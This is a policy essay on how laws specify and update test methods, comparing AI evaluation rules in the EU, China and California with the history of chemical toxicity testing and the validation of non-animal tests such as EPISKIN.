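The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems rely on standards that are late. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. The Act states the requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into procedures that a company can follow. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

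The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Slides published by the Council of the EU give the original deadline as April 2025 and the revised one as August 2026. Companies would have had to comply that same month, leaving them no time to put the standards into practice.

A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, to save time, an AI draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, so a standard could be published with known objections unanswered. The two standards bodies called this "exceptional and temporary".

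The first standard under the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026, three years after the European Commission requested standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Danish Standards reports that it went through a formal vote. The standard covers quality management, which is how a company organises its work, and not how to test a system. In July, the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were still out for public comment, and those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage.

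The *Digital Omnibus* then moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one of the main reasons, and also cited late guidance and member states' failure to set up their national authorities in time.

The Commission had proposed starting the rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. A start date tied to the standards would have given the committees writing them, which include people from the industry, some influence over when the rules began. A fixed date avoids that but can arrive before the standards are ready,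 which was the problem with the original dates.

Article 55's duty to evaluate frontier models began on schedule in August 2025, even though no harmonised standard existed, because companies could comply by using the best methods available. The ability to take effect without waiting for a standard is probably the best argument for a state-of-the-art clause.

### China's question bank

China specifies the form of the test in a standard and lets each company write the questions. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which tells companies how to assess a service before offering it to the public. Each company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover 31 listed risks, from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy.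 The document recommends updating the bank at least once a month.

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A third bank must have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. This limit stops a company from passing by building a model that refuses everything.

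The sample is large enough to give a precise result. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions acceptably, the standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or a little under 1 percentage point. A model whose true rate was 85% would almost never pass by luck. But precision says nothing about how hard the questions are, and the company writes them. One with 2,000 easy questions would meet the numerical requirements as fully as one with 2,000 difficult ones, and monthly updates could replace easy questions with more easy questions.

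The company can change the test questions without approval, because they go stale quickly as users find new ways around a model's refusals. Only the standards body can change the size of the question bank and the pass marks, which stay useful for longer. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the 2024 document in November 2025, after about twenty months, which is quick for a standard but slow compared with the release of new models.

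The Chinese test's design would be hard to transfer to the dangerous capabilities that worry European and American legislators. The test measures whether a service produces prohibited content, so it is mainly a safeguard evaluation. Writing another 100 questions for such an evaluation takes little work, but nobody could replace Zero Energy every month.

### Tests that officials design

Officials can also run evaluations themselves and choose the method each time. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office do this when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

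The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure for evaluations but does not specify a test method. Most of its provisions on evaluation concern access, which can extend to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and everything the company's employees can use. The company may not impose technical limits that materially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which keeps their questions secret from the company.

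Under these powers, if a company reports that its model cannot do something, Commission officials or experts they appoint can try a better test. The Commission can change its method from one evaluation to the next without amending any legal text. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market while it investigates, if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

The drawback for companies is that they may not learn how the Commission tests until it tests them. The June 2026 US executive order discloses even less, because its process for benchmarking cyber capabilities is classified. Outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark is good or whether the agencies have revised it, and researchers cannot look for faults in its questions.

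### Tests that developers choose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets developers choose how to evaluate their models but requires them to disclose that choice publicly. The act applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses and how it involves outside evaluators. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and their results.

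The act doesn't name a test or set a minimum standard for one. A company can replace its methods at any time if it publishes any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

That makes it easier to punish a company for breaking a commitment than for making a weak one. A company violates the act if it skips a test it committed to, but it may comply by committing to a saturated benchmark and running it faithfully. The act relies on publicity to discourage weak commitments, since researchers, journalists and competitors can read the framework. This should work reasonably well for obvious weaknesses, such as a benchmark that every model passes, but it will work less well for weaknesses that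 only show up in unpublished details, such as how long each attempt was allowed to run.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These will help less if auditors check only whether a company ran the tests it promised, and not whether the tests were good.

### The argument over "state of the art"

A state-of-the-art clause can take effect before anyone has written a standard. It also does not go out of date, because the law requires a better method when one appears, without any legislator or committee having to act. Companies therefore have a continuing reason to keep up with new methods, whereas under a named test they know exactly when they have done enough.

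The main objection to such a clause is that nobody can say precisely what it requires, so the companies it regulates end up deciding. GovAI's report provides some evidence for this. It concludes that the existing European requirements leave companies "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and report the results. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their evaluations are difficult to compare. An official who reads two reports may be unable to tell whether one model is more dangerous or its developer just tested it more thoroughly.

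The code seems intended to stop regulated companies from deciding among themselves what counts as state of the art. Its glossary lets them decide what counts as "best practice", which it defines as whatever the developers of systemic-risk models accept as best. But it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". If five companies all use the same mediocre benchmark, their agreement therefore doesn't make it state of the art, and they are behind the state of the art if a university or government institute has published something better.

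This defence works only if somebody outside the companies knows what the state of the art is. Otherwise, the regulator would have to ask the companies. The code's lead drafters doubted that the Commission had this knowledge. They praised the AI Office's staff but warned that constant deadlines had left it "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They called for a unit to do that, and for the office's AI safety team to grow to 100 people.

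Outside expertise is scarcer for biological risks than for cyber risks. In cyber testing, the UK's institute has built harder test networks than most companies would need, and it publishes enough about them for a regulator to recognise a weak company test. In biology, much of the relevant detail is too dangerous to publish. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks. This seems a sensible place to start standardising, because it would make results easier to compare without prescribing the test.

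Companies, by contrast, complain that they cannot know in advance whether their evaluations are good enough. When a clause's requirements update automatically, they can change without notice. The problem became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies. The code reduces this uncertainty by giving signatories a detailed text to follow, but it cannot offer the legal protection that a harmonised standard would.

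A state-of-the-art evaluation isn't necessarily valid, because in a young field even the best method may be poor. OpenAI's test of whether its models exceed their permissions may have been as good as any in September 2026, but the company cautioned against reading too much into GPT-6 Astra's perfect result. If a law required only state-of-the-art evaluations, a regulator would have to accept such a test. The European code also calls for internal and external validity, which gives a regulator grounds to reject the best available method if it doesn't work.

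On balance, the clause states the duty well but is a poor guide to what counts as meeting it. It kept the European duty from stalling when the standards were late, and no specific test of cyber capabilities named in the law would have stayed useful through 2026. But it means that whoever judges compliance, rather than legislators, must choose the tests. Doing so takes staff, some published basis for comparison and access to models, and the Commission now has that access.

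| Law | Where the test method sits | Who can change it, and how fast | Who judges whether it was good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's facial recognition act, 2022 to 2026 | Statute, which named a NIST test | Legislature for the name and pass mark; NIST for the test's content, often | Nobody, once the statute had named it |
| EU, frontier models | Developer's choice, within a voluntary code | Developer at any time; code reviewed at least every two years | The Commission, with fines since August 2026 |
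| EU, high-risk systems | Harmonised standards | Standards bodies; three years to the first standard | The Commission reviews each standard |
| EU, the Commission's own evaluations | Officials' choice | The Commission, for each evaluation | The Commission |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Classified process | Federal agencies at any time | The same agencies |
| China's TC260-003, 2024 | Standard for the form, company for the questions | Standards body, after about twenty months; company, ideally monthly | Assessors, against fixed pass marks |
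| California's SB 53 | Developer's published framework | Developer at any time, with notice within 30 days | The public; the attorney general enforces the framework |

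## How chemical laws name test methods, and how they change them

Some chemical laws have been in force for more than sixty years, long enough to show what happened to the tests their drafters chose. Legislators have tied a legal duty to a toxicity test in at least five ways. They have written the test into the statute, copied it into a regulation, asked for information and left the choice of test to a separate list, ordered officials to review the tests regularly, or allowed only validated tests.

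### A rat test in the statute

The US Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960 determines which household products need a warning label. The U.S. Code's *Hazardous Substances* chapter defines a substance as "highly toxic" if a single oral dose of 50 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills at least half of a group of ten or more white rats within fourteen days. Each rat must weigh between 200 and 300 grams. The definition also includes similar tests in which rats inhale the substance or rabbits have it on their bare skin. The label of a highly toxic product must carry the words "danger" and "poison".

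Congress has amended this section of the Act in eight different years but has changed the definition only once, in 2008, when it replaced the word "Secretary" with "Commission" because a different agency had taken over. The definition was still in force in August 2026, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* checked then. The OECD withdrew its own classical lethal-dose test in 2002.

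Ten rats give only a rough answer. Suppose the dose would kill 40% of all rats, which makes the substance a little less toxic than the definition's 50%. The chance that at least five rats in a group of ten die anyway is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.37,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k rats out of ten. More than a third of such substances would get the label. A larger group would reduce the error, and the Act allows one but doesn't require it. An agency in charge of the method could have raised the minimum years ago, but only Congress can rewrite a statutory definition.

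The same section once defined flammable substances by a test as well. A substance was "flammable" if its vapour caught fire between 20 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit in a particular instrument, the Tagliabue Open Cup Tester. In 1978 Congress deleted those figures and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to set the definitions and test methods by regulation, but it left the rat test in the statute.

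CPSC's *Hazardous Substances and Articles; Administration and Enforcement Regulations* (2012) added an "alternative to the definition", which lets a company rely instead on cell-based tests or computer models that the Commission has approved, or on a combined assessment of the existing evidence. Congress had not made this change in 52 years, but the Commission completed it in December 2012, about six months after proposing it.

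Animal welfare groups had asked the CPSC to remove nearly all the animal tests from its regulations. It refused, explaining that manufacturers did not have to use the tests, but that they set a baseline for judging the alternatives. It added that the tests were the baseline because testers had traditionally used them, "not because they are considered superior to other methods".

The rat test therefore remains a reference standard, which means regulators treat its result as true when they judge a new test. A replacement that disagrees with the rat test looks wrong even when it predicts human poisoning better. The regulation also cannot repeal the Act, which classes a substance that kills enough rats as highly toxic whatever a newer laboratory test shows. Only data on human experience take precedence over the rat result.

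### The drug law's animal tests

US drug law referred to animal tests more loosely. For about sixty years it let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ask for "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before a company tried a drug on people. In December 2022 Congress replaced the phrase with "nonclinical tests", which covers animal studies, cell-based tests and computer models. FDA Law Blog's *Separating the Hype from the Hyperbole Surrounding FDORA’s Alternatives to Animal Testing* called the change "mostly symbolic" and predicted that it would take many years to have a measurable effect.

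One reason for the delay is that the FDA's own regulations still referred to animal tests. The House version of the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require the FDA to update them. It lists 21 provisions that need rewording and also covers any the drafters missed. The Senate passed its version on December 16, 2025 (Buntz, 2025), and the House followed in July 2026, but by late September the two chambers had not agreed on a single text.

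On September 21, 2026, the agency acted without waiting for them and announced a direct final rule (FDA, 2026). This kind of rule takes effect without a second round of consultation, but a significant adverse comment by December 7, 2026 would force the FDA to withdraw it and use the slower procedure. The new wording can take effect on February 4, 2027 at the earliest, more than four years after Congress changed the statute, according to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026).

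The rule may have little practical effect, because it doesn't forbid animal studies or change how much evidence the FDA wants. Rise for Animals, which campaigns for the change, accepts that companies may keep testing on animals as before. But drug companies and FDA reviewers work from the regulations, so the old wording still suggested that the agency expected animal data. Officials copy a statute's wording into regulations, guidance and forms, and amending the statute doesn't change those copies.

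### Methods copied into a regulation

The European Union put its toxicity tests in a lower-level law, Regulation 440/2008, which the European Commission can amend without a new act of the Parliament and Council. For years the regulation's annex reproduced each method in full, usually from an OECD Test Guideline, which let readers find the whole test in one official text. But EU regulations are published in 24 languages, so each revision of a long laboratory procedure required a lot of translation. Whenever the OECD revised a guideline, the EU's copy was out of date until the Commission amended the annex.

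In 2023 the Commission added a new opening to the annex, called Part 0, which lists methods by title and year instead of reproducing them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2573* (2025) shows what an update now involves. It made these changes to the list:

- It added three new OECD tests for effects on the environment.
- It moved three tests for eye damage and skin allergy to their latest versions.
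- It updated seven more entries because the OECD had corrected the guidelines in 2024.
- It added four European standards for measuring how much dust a powdered nanomaterial gives off.

The amendment also replaced three full-length methods in the older parts of the annex with short notes referring the reader to Part 0. The methods covered acute inhalation toxicity, binding to the human oestrogen receptor, and substances that catch fire in air.

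Two of the OECD tests give a rough measure of the remaining lag. Test Guideline 321, a new test, measures how much a chemical builds up in a small freshwater crustacean. Test Guideline 442D, an updated one, measures how skin cells respond to substances that may cause allergies. Both OECD versions date from 2024. The European Commission adopted its amendment on 18 December 2025, and it took effect on 8 January 2026, so the lag for each test was about one to two years.

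The dust standards took far longer. They date from 2019 and reached the list about six years later. Part one of the same series, a guide to choosing among them, was apparently already listed, since the Commission did not count it among the additions. Listing a method by reference makes an update short, but somebody still has to start one, and the Commission has to consult interested parties and get an opinion from a committee of member states.

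### Static and dynamic reference

Part 0 uses static references, which cite one dated version of a test. A dynamic reference cites whichever version is current. The FDA has used both for the same handbook and describes what happened in its Federal Register notice (2026).

In 1972 the FDA adopted a policy that, where no regulation prescribed a method of analysis, its enforcement work would use the methods in the "latest edition" of a handbook from the Association of Official Analytical Chemists (AOAC), which was a dynamic reference. In 1982 a general federal rule limited such references to the edition the government had approved and excluded later ones. The FDA therefore inserted the edition then in use but kept the original words, so the regulation cited the "latest edition (13th Ed., 1980)".

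For the next 44 years, the 1980 edition remained the latest in law. The FDA proposed to revoke the regulation in July 2022, and the revocation took effect on March 23, 2026. The agency estimated that this would save nothing because its practice would not change. It already used other methods where they suited the task better, so the outdated reference probably did little harm in the laboratory, but it was a problem for anyone who read the regulation to find out which methods the FDA used.

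### Asking for information and listing the tests elsewhere

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2007, separates the information a company must supply from the methods it may use to get it. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must supply information on the substance's hazards, such as whether it damages the eyes, and larger tonnages require more information. Regulation 440/2008 lists the accepted tests. Article 13 of REACH also allows other international methods that the Commission or the European Chemicals Agency recognises as appropriate. An annex lets a company rely on existing data, similar substances or computer models if it meets certain conditions.

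These alternatives make the lag in Part 0 less serious than it looks, because a company can sometimes comply using a good new test before the Commission lists it.

The separation is incomplete, however. Stoykova (2025), in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, points out that REACH's standard information requirements are largely built around animal tests. A law can therefore appear to require only information about a hazard while allowing only one kind of test to provide it. For skin allergy, for example, the annex originally called for a test on live animals and named one on mice as the first choice. After the OECD adopted its first non-animal methods for this hazard in 2015, the Commission had to amend the annex in 2016 to make such methods the default.

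Officials can also be more cautious than the law they apply. REACH permits animal testing only as a last resort, yet Stoykova finds more stagnation under REACH than under EU law on food safety or cosmetics. The explanations include slow validation and authorities' reluctance to accept new methods. When the law's wording is flexible, the regulator rather than the legislator decides which tests to accept, and a regulator who would be blamed for missing a hazard has reason to prefer the familiar test.

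A US pesticide case gives an idea of how long it takes to persuade a regulator. *New Approach Methodologies in U.S. Chemical Regulation* (Bettmann, 2026) describes how the manufacturer of the fungicide chlorothalonil developed a way to assess its inhalation toxicity without following a standard guideline. Bettmann works for a science group linked to the animal rights organisation PETA and presents the case as a success. The manufacturer worked with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a panel of outside scientists examined the approach in 2018. The EPA first relied on it in a draft risk assessment in 2021. No legislature had to act, but it took about three years after the panel's review for the EPA to use the approach for one hazard of one pesticide. The next company should have an easier time, since the OECD published the approach as a case study in 2022.

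### A duty to review the tests

Legislators can also order an agency to keep its methods up to date. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA require companies to test chemicals using methods it prescribes. Section 4 requires the agency to review the adequacy of those methods at least once every twelve months and, if necessary, begin proceedings to revise them.

The 1980 handbook lasted so long because it was forgotten. A review clause makes it harder to forget a test, but the agency decides whether a revision is necessary, and it can comply every year by concluding that nothing needs to change. The agency also only has to begin proceedings, so if a revision takes three years, a fault will remain uncorrected through three annual reviews.

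Congress gave a more specific instruction when it amended the Act in June 2016. It told the EPA to reduce tests on vertebrate animals where that was practicable and scientifically justified, and gave it two years to write a strategic plan. The plan Bettmann cites is dated June 22, 2018, exactly two years after the amendment became law. The agency followed it with a wider work plan in 2020. Outsiders can notice a missing plan more easily than a careless annual review, which may leave no trace. The weakness of such a deadline is that the agency can meet it by writing a plan, without replacing any tests.

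### Waiting for validated tests

The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required the EPA to screen pesticides for interference with human hormones, using "appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information". The EPA had until 1998 to develop the screening programme and until 1999 to put it into operation. It issued its first test orders, for 67 chemicals, in October 2009, ten years late.

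The main obstacle was the lack of validated tests. In 1998 an advisory committee recommended a set of quick screens, then larger animal studies of the substances the screens flagged. The agency then had to standardise the screens, try them in different laboratories and submit them to outside review before it ordered any company to use them.

The set eventually contained eleven screens, and the EPA waited for all of them, which made delays more likely. If each test independently has a 90% chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all eleven are ready is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%.

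Validation explains only part of the delay. The agency also had to choose the first chemicals and work out how companies would share the cost of testing them. The statute was also less strict than its reputation, because it allowed "other scientifically relevant information" alongside validated tests. The EPA later made more use of that phrase. In 2015, six years after the first orders, it announced that it would accept certain rapid cell-based tests and computer models in place of some of the original screens, a set that had taken thirteen years to assemble. Its ToxCast programme, which began in 2007, now holds results from more than 1,000 cell-based tests and covers nearly 10,000 chemicals, according to Bettmann.

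Asking for validation made sense because a poor screen could have flagged hundreds of harmless pesticides or cleared harmful ones, and manufacturers could have challenged the results in court. But the statute set no consequence for delay. Pesticides stayed on sale while the EPA worked on the tests, and no manufacturer had to run the new screens until 2009. A company that expected a bad result therefore had an incentive to ask for another study of the test's reliability.

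Requirements of this kind also tend to protect old tests. Stoykova notes that the standard animal tests became the gold standard without comprehensive validation. Rise for Animals makes the same complaint about the FDA, whose September announcement referred to "validated alternatives" but to animal studies "when they remain appropriate". If only new tests must be validated, a weak old test can stay in use because nobody has measured how weak it is.

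The endocrine programme most clearly shows the risk of letting only validated evaluations count under an AI law. The programme could not start until its tests were validated, so no testing took place while good tests were lacking. The EU's rules for high-risk AI stalled in a similar way while companies waited for harmonised standards, although legislators at least had to vote for each postponement.

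### The same techniques in an AI law

Each approach has a recognisable equivalent for frontier models. The wording in this table is illustrative.

| Technique | What an AI law might require | What has to happen when the test stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Test in the statute | No release if the model completes a named 32-step attack in more than 1 of 10 attempts | The legislature amends the act |
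| Test copied into a regulation | Developers run the tasks printed in the annex, with the scoring rule printed beside them | The agency writes new tasks and publishes them |
| Information requirement with a separate list | Developers show whether the model can break into a defended company network without human help, using a listed test or an equivalent | The developer uses a better test, or the agency changes the list |
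| Periodic review | The agency reviews every listed evaluation twice a year | The agency finds the fault and begins a revision |
| Validated tests only | Only evaluations that an independent body has validated count | The body validates a replacement first |

Copying a test method into a legal annex has an extra drawback for AI, because printing an evaluation's tasks would reveal them to developers and their models. A list that only refers to tests can name an evaluation while keeping its questions secret.

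A legal reference to an AI test also needs more detail than a reference to a chemical test. "Test Guideline 321 (2024)" identifies a complete procedure, but the name of a simulated network leaves out the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on, all of which affect the result. A static reference would have to specify all of these settings, and would therefore freeze them all.

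The information requirement looks the most promising of the five, provided that it describes the danger and not a test result. For example, "Can the model break into a defended network?" will still be a sensible question after Zero Energy is obsolete. The requirement should come with a list of accepted tests, so that companies know at least one acceptable way to answer, and the list needs a review date. When Virginia's facial recognition act expired, so did the duty to test. A better clause would let only the listed test expire and still require the developer to answer the question by another method.

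### Whether a dynamic reference gives away the power to make law

A dynamic reference is appealing because AI tests become outdated quickly. A statute could require developers to run the current version of a cyber test maintained by an expert institute. Whenever the institute's engineers updated the test, they would immediately change what the law requires.

The objection is that nobody elected the people who would change the test. By making it harder or easier, they could decide which companies may release a model. They might work for another country's government or for an organisation that AI companies pay. The US government has taken this problem seriously since 1982, when it barred federal regulations from incorporating future editions of outside publications.

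The usual defence of letting an outside body control the test method is that the legislature keeps the duty, the threshold and the consequence. For AI, this holds only if the threshold describes a real-world ability and a public official decides which score on the current version of the test corresponds to it. If the law sets the threshold as a score, anyone who changes the test changes the threshold too. A model that sometimes succeeds on the current version might fail a harder one every time, so an update could release it from regulation without any change to the text of the law.

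Officials can also keep a veto. A new version of the test could take effect after 60 days unless the regulator objected. The regulator would remain responsible for the result, but its inaction would no longer keep the old test in force. The AI Act's delegated acts already work similarly. But a veto is of little use if no one on the regulator's staff can tell whether the new version is better.

REACH suggests a third answer, which is to accept the outside body's test as one way of complying without requiring it. A developer that thought the test unfair could propose another and defend it. The body could no longer decide alone which tests are acceptable, but it would still have a great deal of influence because most companies prefer a test that regulators already accept.

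The FDA chose a different solution when it revoked its handbook rule. Some commenters on the proposal asked it to keep the rule and cite the latest AOAC edition. The agency declined because, according to its Federal Register notice, it would still have been tied to AOAC's methods when another organization's might be more suitable. A dynamic reference keeps the cited edition current but doesn't help if the publisher falls behind. The FDA now names its preferred methods in its own manuals and online collections, which it can revise without making a new rule.

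Other commenters worried that this would make the FDA less predictable and let it use methods that nobody had validated. The agency answered that it publishes its methods and that its regulatory laboratories are accredited to an international standard that requires validation. That is a reasonable answer from an agency with its own laboratories and a long record of analysing food and drugs. A new AI regulator would have less claim to that trust, particularly if its tests were secret, and companies would have no earlier results to judge its choices by.

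Whichever route legislators choose, the regulator needs the power to switch to a different organisation's test. NIST renamed its face recognition programme but kept running it, so Virginia's outdated reference could still be matched to an existing programme. An AI evaluator could lose its funding or its access to models, and there would then be no current version of its test for companies to use, even if the law required one.

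## How a toxicity test is validated

Before a toxicity test can become an OECD Test Guideline, somebody has to show that it is reliable and relevant. An annex to the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (Guidance Document 34, 2005) gives the history of a test that uses artificial human skin instead of live rabbits. The test became a Test Guideline roughly a decade after its first trials in the mid-1990s.

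### From rabbits to artificial skin

A corrosive chemical destroys skin permanently. Laboratories used to test whether a chemical was corrosive by putting it on a rabbit. The replacement test uses a small sheet of human skin cells, grown in layers with a working outer barrier. A technician puts the chemical on the sheet, rinses it off after a set time, and adds a dye that living cells convert. The less dye the sheet converts, the more cells the chemical has killed.

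The developers of a test first state its purpose, what it measures, why that measurement should reflect the harm, and how they will use it to classify a chemical. The biological case for testing corrosive chemicals on artificial skin was strong, because these chemicals either eat through the skin's barrier, as strong acids do, or pass through it quickly and poison the cells beneath, and both processes kill cells in the artificial sheet. The rule for classifying a chemical from the measurement is called a prediction model. At one stage, the prediction model for a skin sheet called EpiDerm classified a chemical as corrosive if, after three minutes, the sheet converted less than half as much dye as an untreated sheet.

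A small trial called prevalidation then checks whether the written instructions work when other people follow them. Three laboratories tested 50 chemicals on Skin², an early skin sheet. The samples carried codes instead of names, so that knowing a sample was an acid, for example, could not influence how a technician read an unclear result. Each laboratory got consistent results when it repeated its tests, but one identified 64% of the corrosive chemicals, another 84% and the third 96%. The organisers concluded that the protocol needed tighter wording and the laboratories needed better training.

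The full validation study followed in 1996, with 60 new chemicals and four competing tests. A separate committee spent almost a year choosing and obtaining the chemicals, because it wanted at least one original rabbit study for each. It also limited the number of extreme acids and alkalis. A pH measurement is enough to identify these, so including many would have raised every test's score without showing that the tests were useful. An outside organisation coded the samples, and nobody broke the code until the laboratories had submitted their results to the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM), the EU body sponsoring the study.

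Two of the four tests met acceptance criteria that the organisers had set in advance. One measured the electrical resistance of rat skin, and the other used a skin sheet called EPISKIN. Skin² failed. The US Department of Transportation had accepted it in 1994 based on the manufacturer's own data, but in the blind study it missed 57% of the corrosive chemicals under the protocol the department had approved. That protocol exposed the skin to each chemical for only ten seconds.

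### Sensitivity, specificity and applicability domain

A test's sensitivity is the share of harmful chemicals it identifies as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless chemicals it identifies as harmless. Under the better of its two prediction models, EPISKIN had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 80%. For 30 corrosive and 30 non-corrosive chemicals, these rates give the following results.

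| | Corrosive in rabbits | Not corrosive in rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| EPISKIN result: corrosive | 25 | 6 |
| EPISKIN result: not corrosive | 5 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Sensitivity is 25/30 (83%) and specificity is 24/30 (80%). Thirty chemicals is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 66% to 93%.

A regulator cannot tell from these two figures how far to trust a single result, because that also depends on how common corrosive chemicals are. In the table, 25 of the 31 chemicals that tested corrosive (81%) were corrosive. Suppose instead that a company tests 1,000 chemicals of which only 50 are corrosive. The test will flag about 42 of those 50 but also 190 of the 950 non-corrosive ones, so only 18% of its positive results will be right. Its negative results will be right 99% of the time. The test would therefore be good for screening out non-corrosive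 chemicals, but a positive result alone would be a poor basis for a ban.

A test's applicability domain is the range of substances on which it has been shown to work. Some substances convert the dye themselves, which can make dead skin look alive, so they need extra controls. Averages can hide poor performance on one class of substances. If four of EPISKIN's five misses had come from a single chemical class with five corrosive members, its sensitivity would have been 20% inside that class and 96% outside it. It would then be sensible to exclude the class from the domain. But developers who choose exclusions after seeing the results can make almost any test look good, so they should confirm on new chemicals that the test works in the narrower domain.

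### When the reference standard is wrong

In the table, every disagreement with the rabbit test counts as an error by EPISKIN. Rabbit results vary too, so some of the disagreements may have been errors in the rabbit test. The organisers of the skin study therefore based their acceptance criteria on the best result a new test could achieve, given the variability of the rabbit data. This is why they could call scores in the low eighties acceptable.

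The size of the allowance follows from how often the old test agrees with itself. Suppose the old test gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the chemical is harmful or harmless, and that an error in one run doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Two runs on the same chemical agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement, *r*, is

r = (1 − e)² + e².

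Solving for *e* gives

e = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2.

If two runs agree 78% of the time, *e* is about 0.13. A perfect new test would match the old one only when the old one was right, which is about 87% of the time. A regulator who insisted on 90% agreement would reject a test that never made a mistake. (The 78% is an illustration and does not describe a particular animal test.)

The same reasoning shows what a fair pass mark would be. If the new test makes errors independently at a rate *f*, the two tests agree with probability (1 − e)(1 − f) + ef. A new test exactly as accurate as the old one would agree with it 78% of the time, the same as a second run of the old test. A new test that agreed 80% of the time would be right on about 90% of chemicals, making it more accurate than the old test despite disagreeing with it on 20% of them. Any new test at least as accurate as the old one would score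 between 78% and 87%, and scores within such a narrow range are hard to tell apart with 60 chemicals.

Errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Most chemicals may be clear cases, with a minority so close to the cutoff that the old test's answer is a coin toss. If 44% of the chemicals were coin tosses and the old test were always right about the rest, two runs would still agree 78% of the time. But the old test would now be wrong on 22% of chemicals. A perfect new test would therefore also match it only 78% of the time, so agreement could no longer distinguish the perfect test from another run of the old one.

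Validation studies reduce this problem by using chemicals with clear reference results. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the borderline chemicals that regulators most need help with.

Repeating the old test cannot reveal errors that it makes every time, such as when a substance burns rabbits but not people. Results from the mouse lymph node test for skin allergy suggest that such errors are common. In this test, technicians put a chemical on a mouse's skin and measure how fast immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. According to figures in the OECD guidance, the mouse test agreed with older guinea pig tests on 86% of 126 chemicals. Human results were available for at most 74 chemicals, and the mouse and guinea pig tests each matched them 72% of the time.

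If the two animal tests had each been wrong 28% of the time, independently of each other, they would have agreed only about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). They agreed 86% of the time, so they were probably wrong about many of the same chemicals. Some of the shared errors may be faults in the human data, and the two comparisons used different sets of chemicals. Even so, the mouse test looked considerably better when judged against the guinea pig results than when judged against the human data, with which it agreed 72% of the time.

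In *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* (2022), van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues argue that regulators should stop relying solely on comparisons with animal results. They would judge a new test mainly on how well it reflects human biology. Where a comparison with animals is appropriate, they would set the pass mark based on how much the animal test's own results vary. The lead author works for a science group linked to PETA, but the co-authors include scientists from the European Commission, the OECD and three US agencies.

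Their proposal is hard to apply because there is too little human data to check the biology against. Most of it comes from accidents, workplaces and a few volunteer studies. Doctors record the chemicals that hurt people but seldom those that do nothing, so nobody can use these records to calculate how often a test raises a false alarm. The OECD guidance therefore accepts animal data as the default reference when there are too few human results. A biological argument can show that a test measures the right kind of thing, but a regulator still has to know how often the test is wrong.

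### Independent review and adoption

After a validation study, experts who had no part in it review the data. Their independence mattered for the mouse lymph node test because its three sponsors worked for Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Zeneca, all companies whose products need safety testing. In 1998 a US government committee, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM), convened a panel of 13 scientists from universities, industry and government, including members from Denmark, Japan and Norway. Each signed a statement that they had no conflict of interest. The panel asked for the original data and further statistical analyses, and discussed its conclusions at a public meeting.

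After the review, each regulator decides whether the validated test suits its own purposes, and OECD countries must agree on a Test Guideline. The EU adopted the artificial skin test in 2000, two years after ECVAM endorsed it. The OECD countries could not agree at first, mainly because the draft required exactly the equipment and materials used in the validation study. At the end of 2001, experts worked out a more general description with some extra conditions, which became Test Guideline 431.

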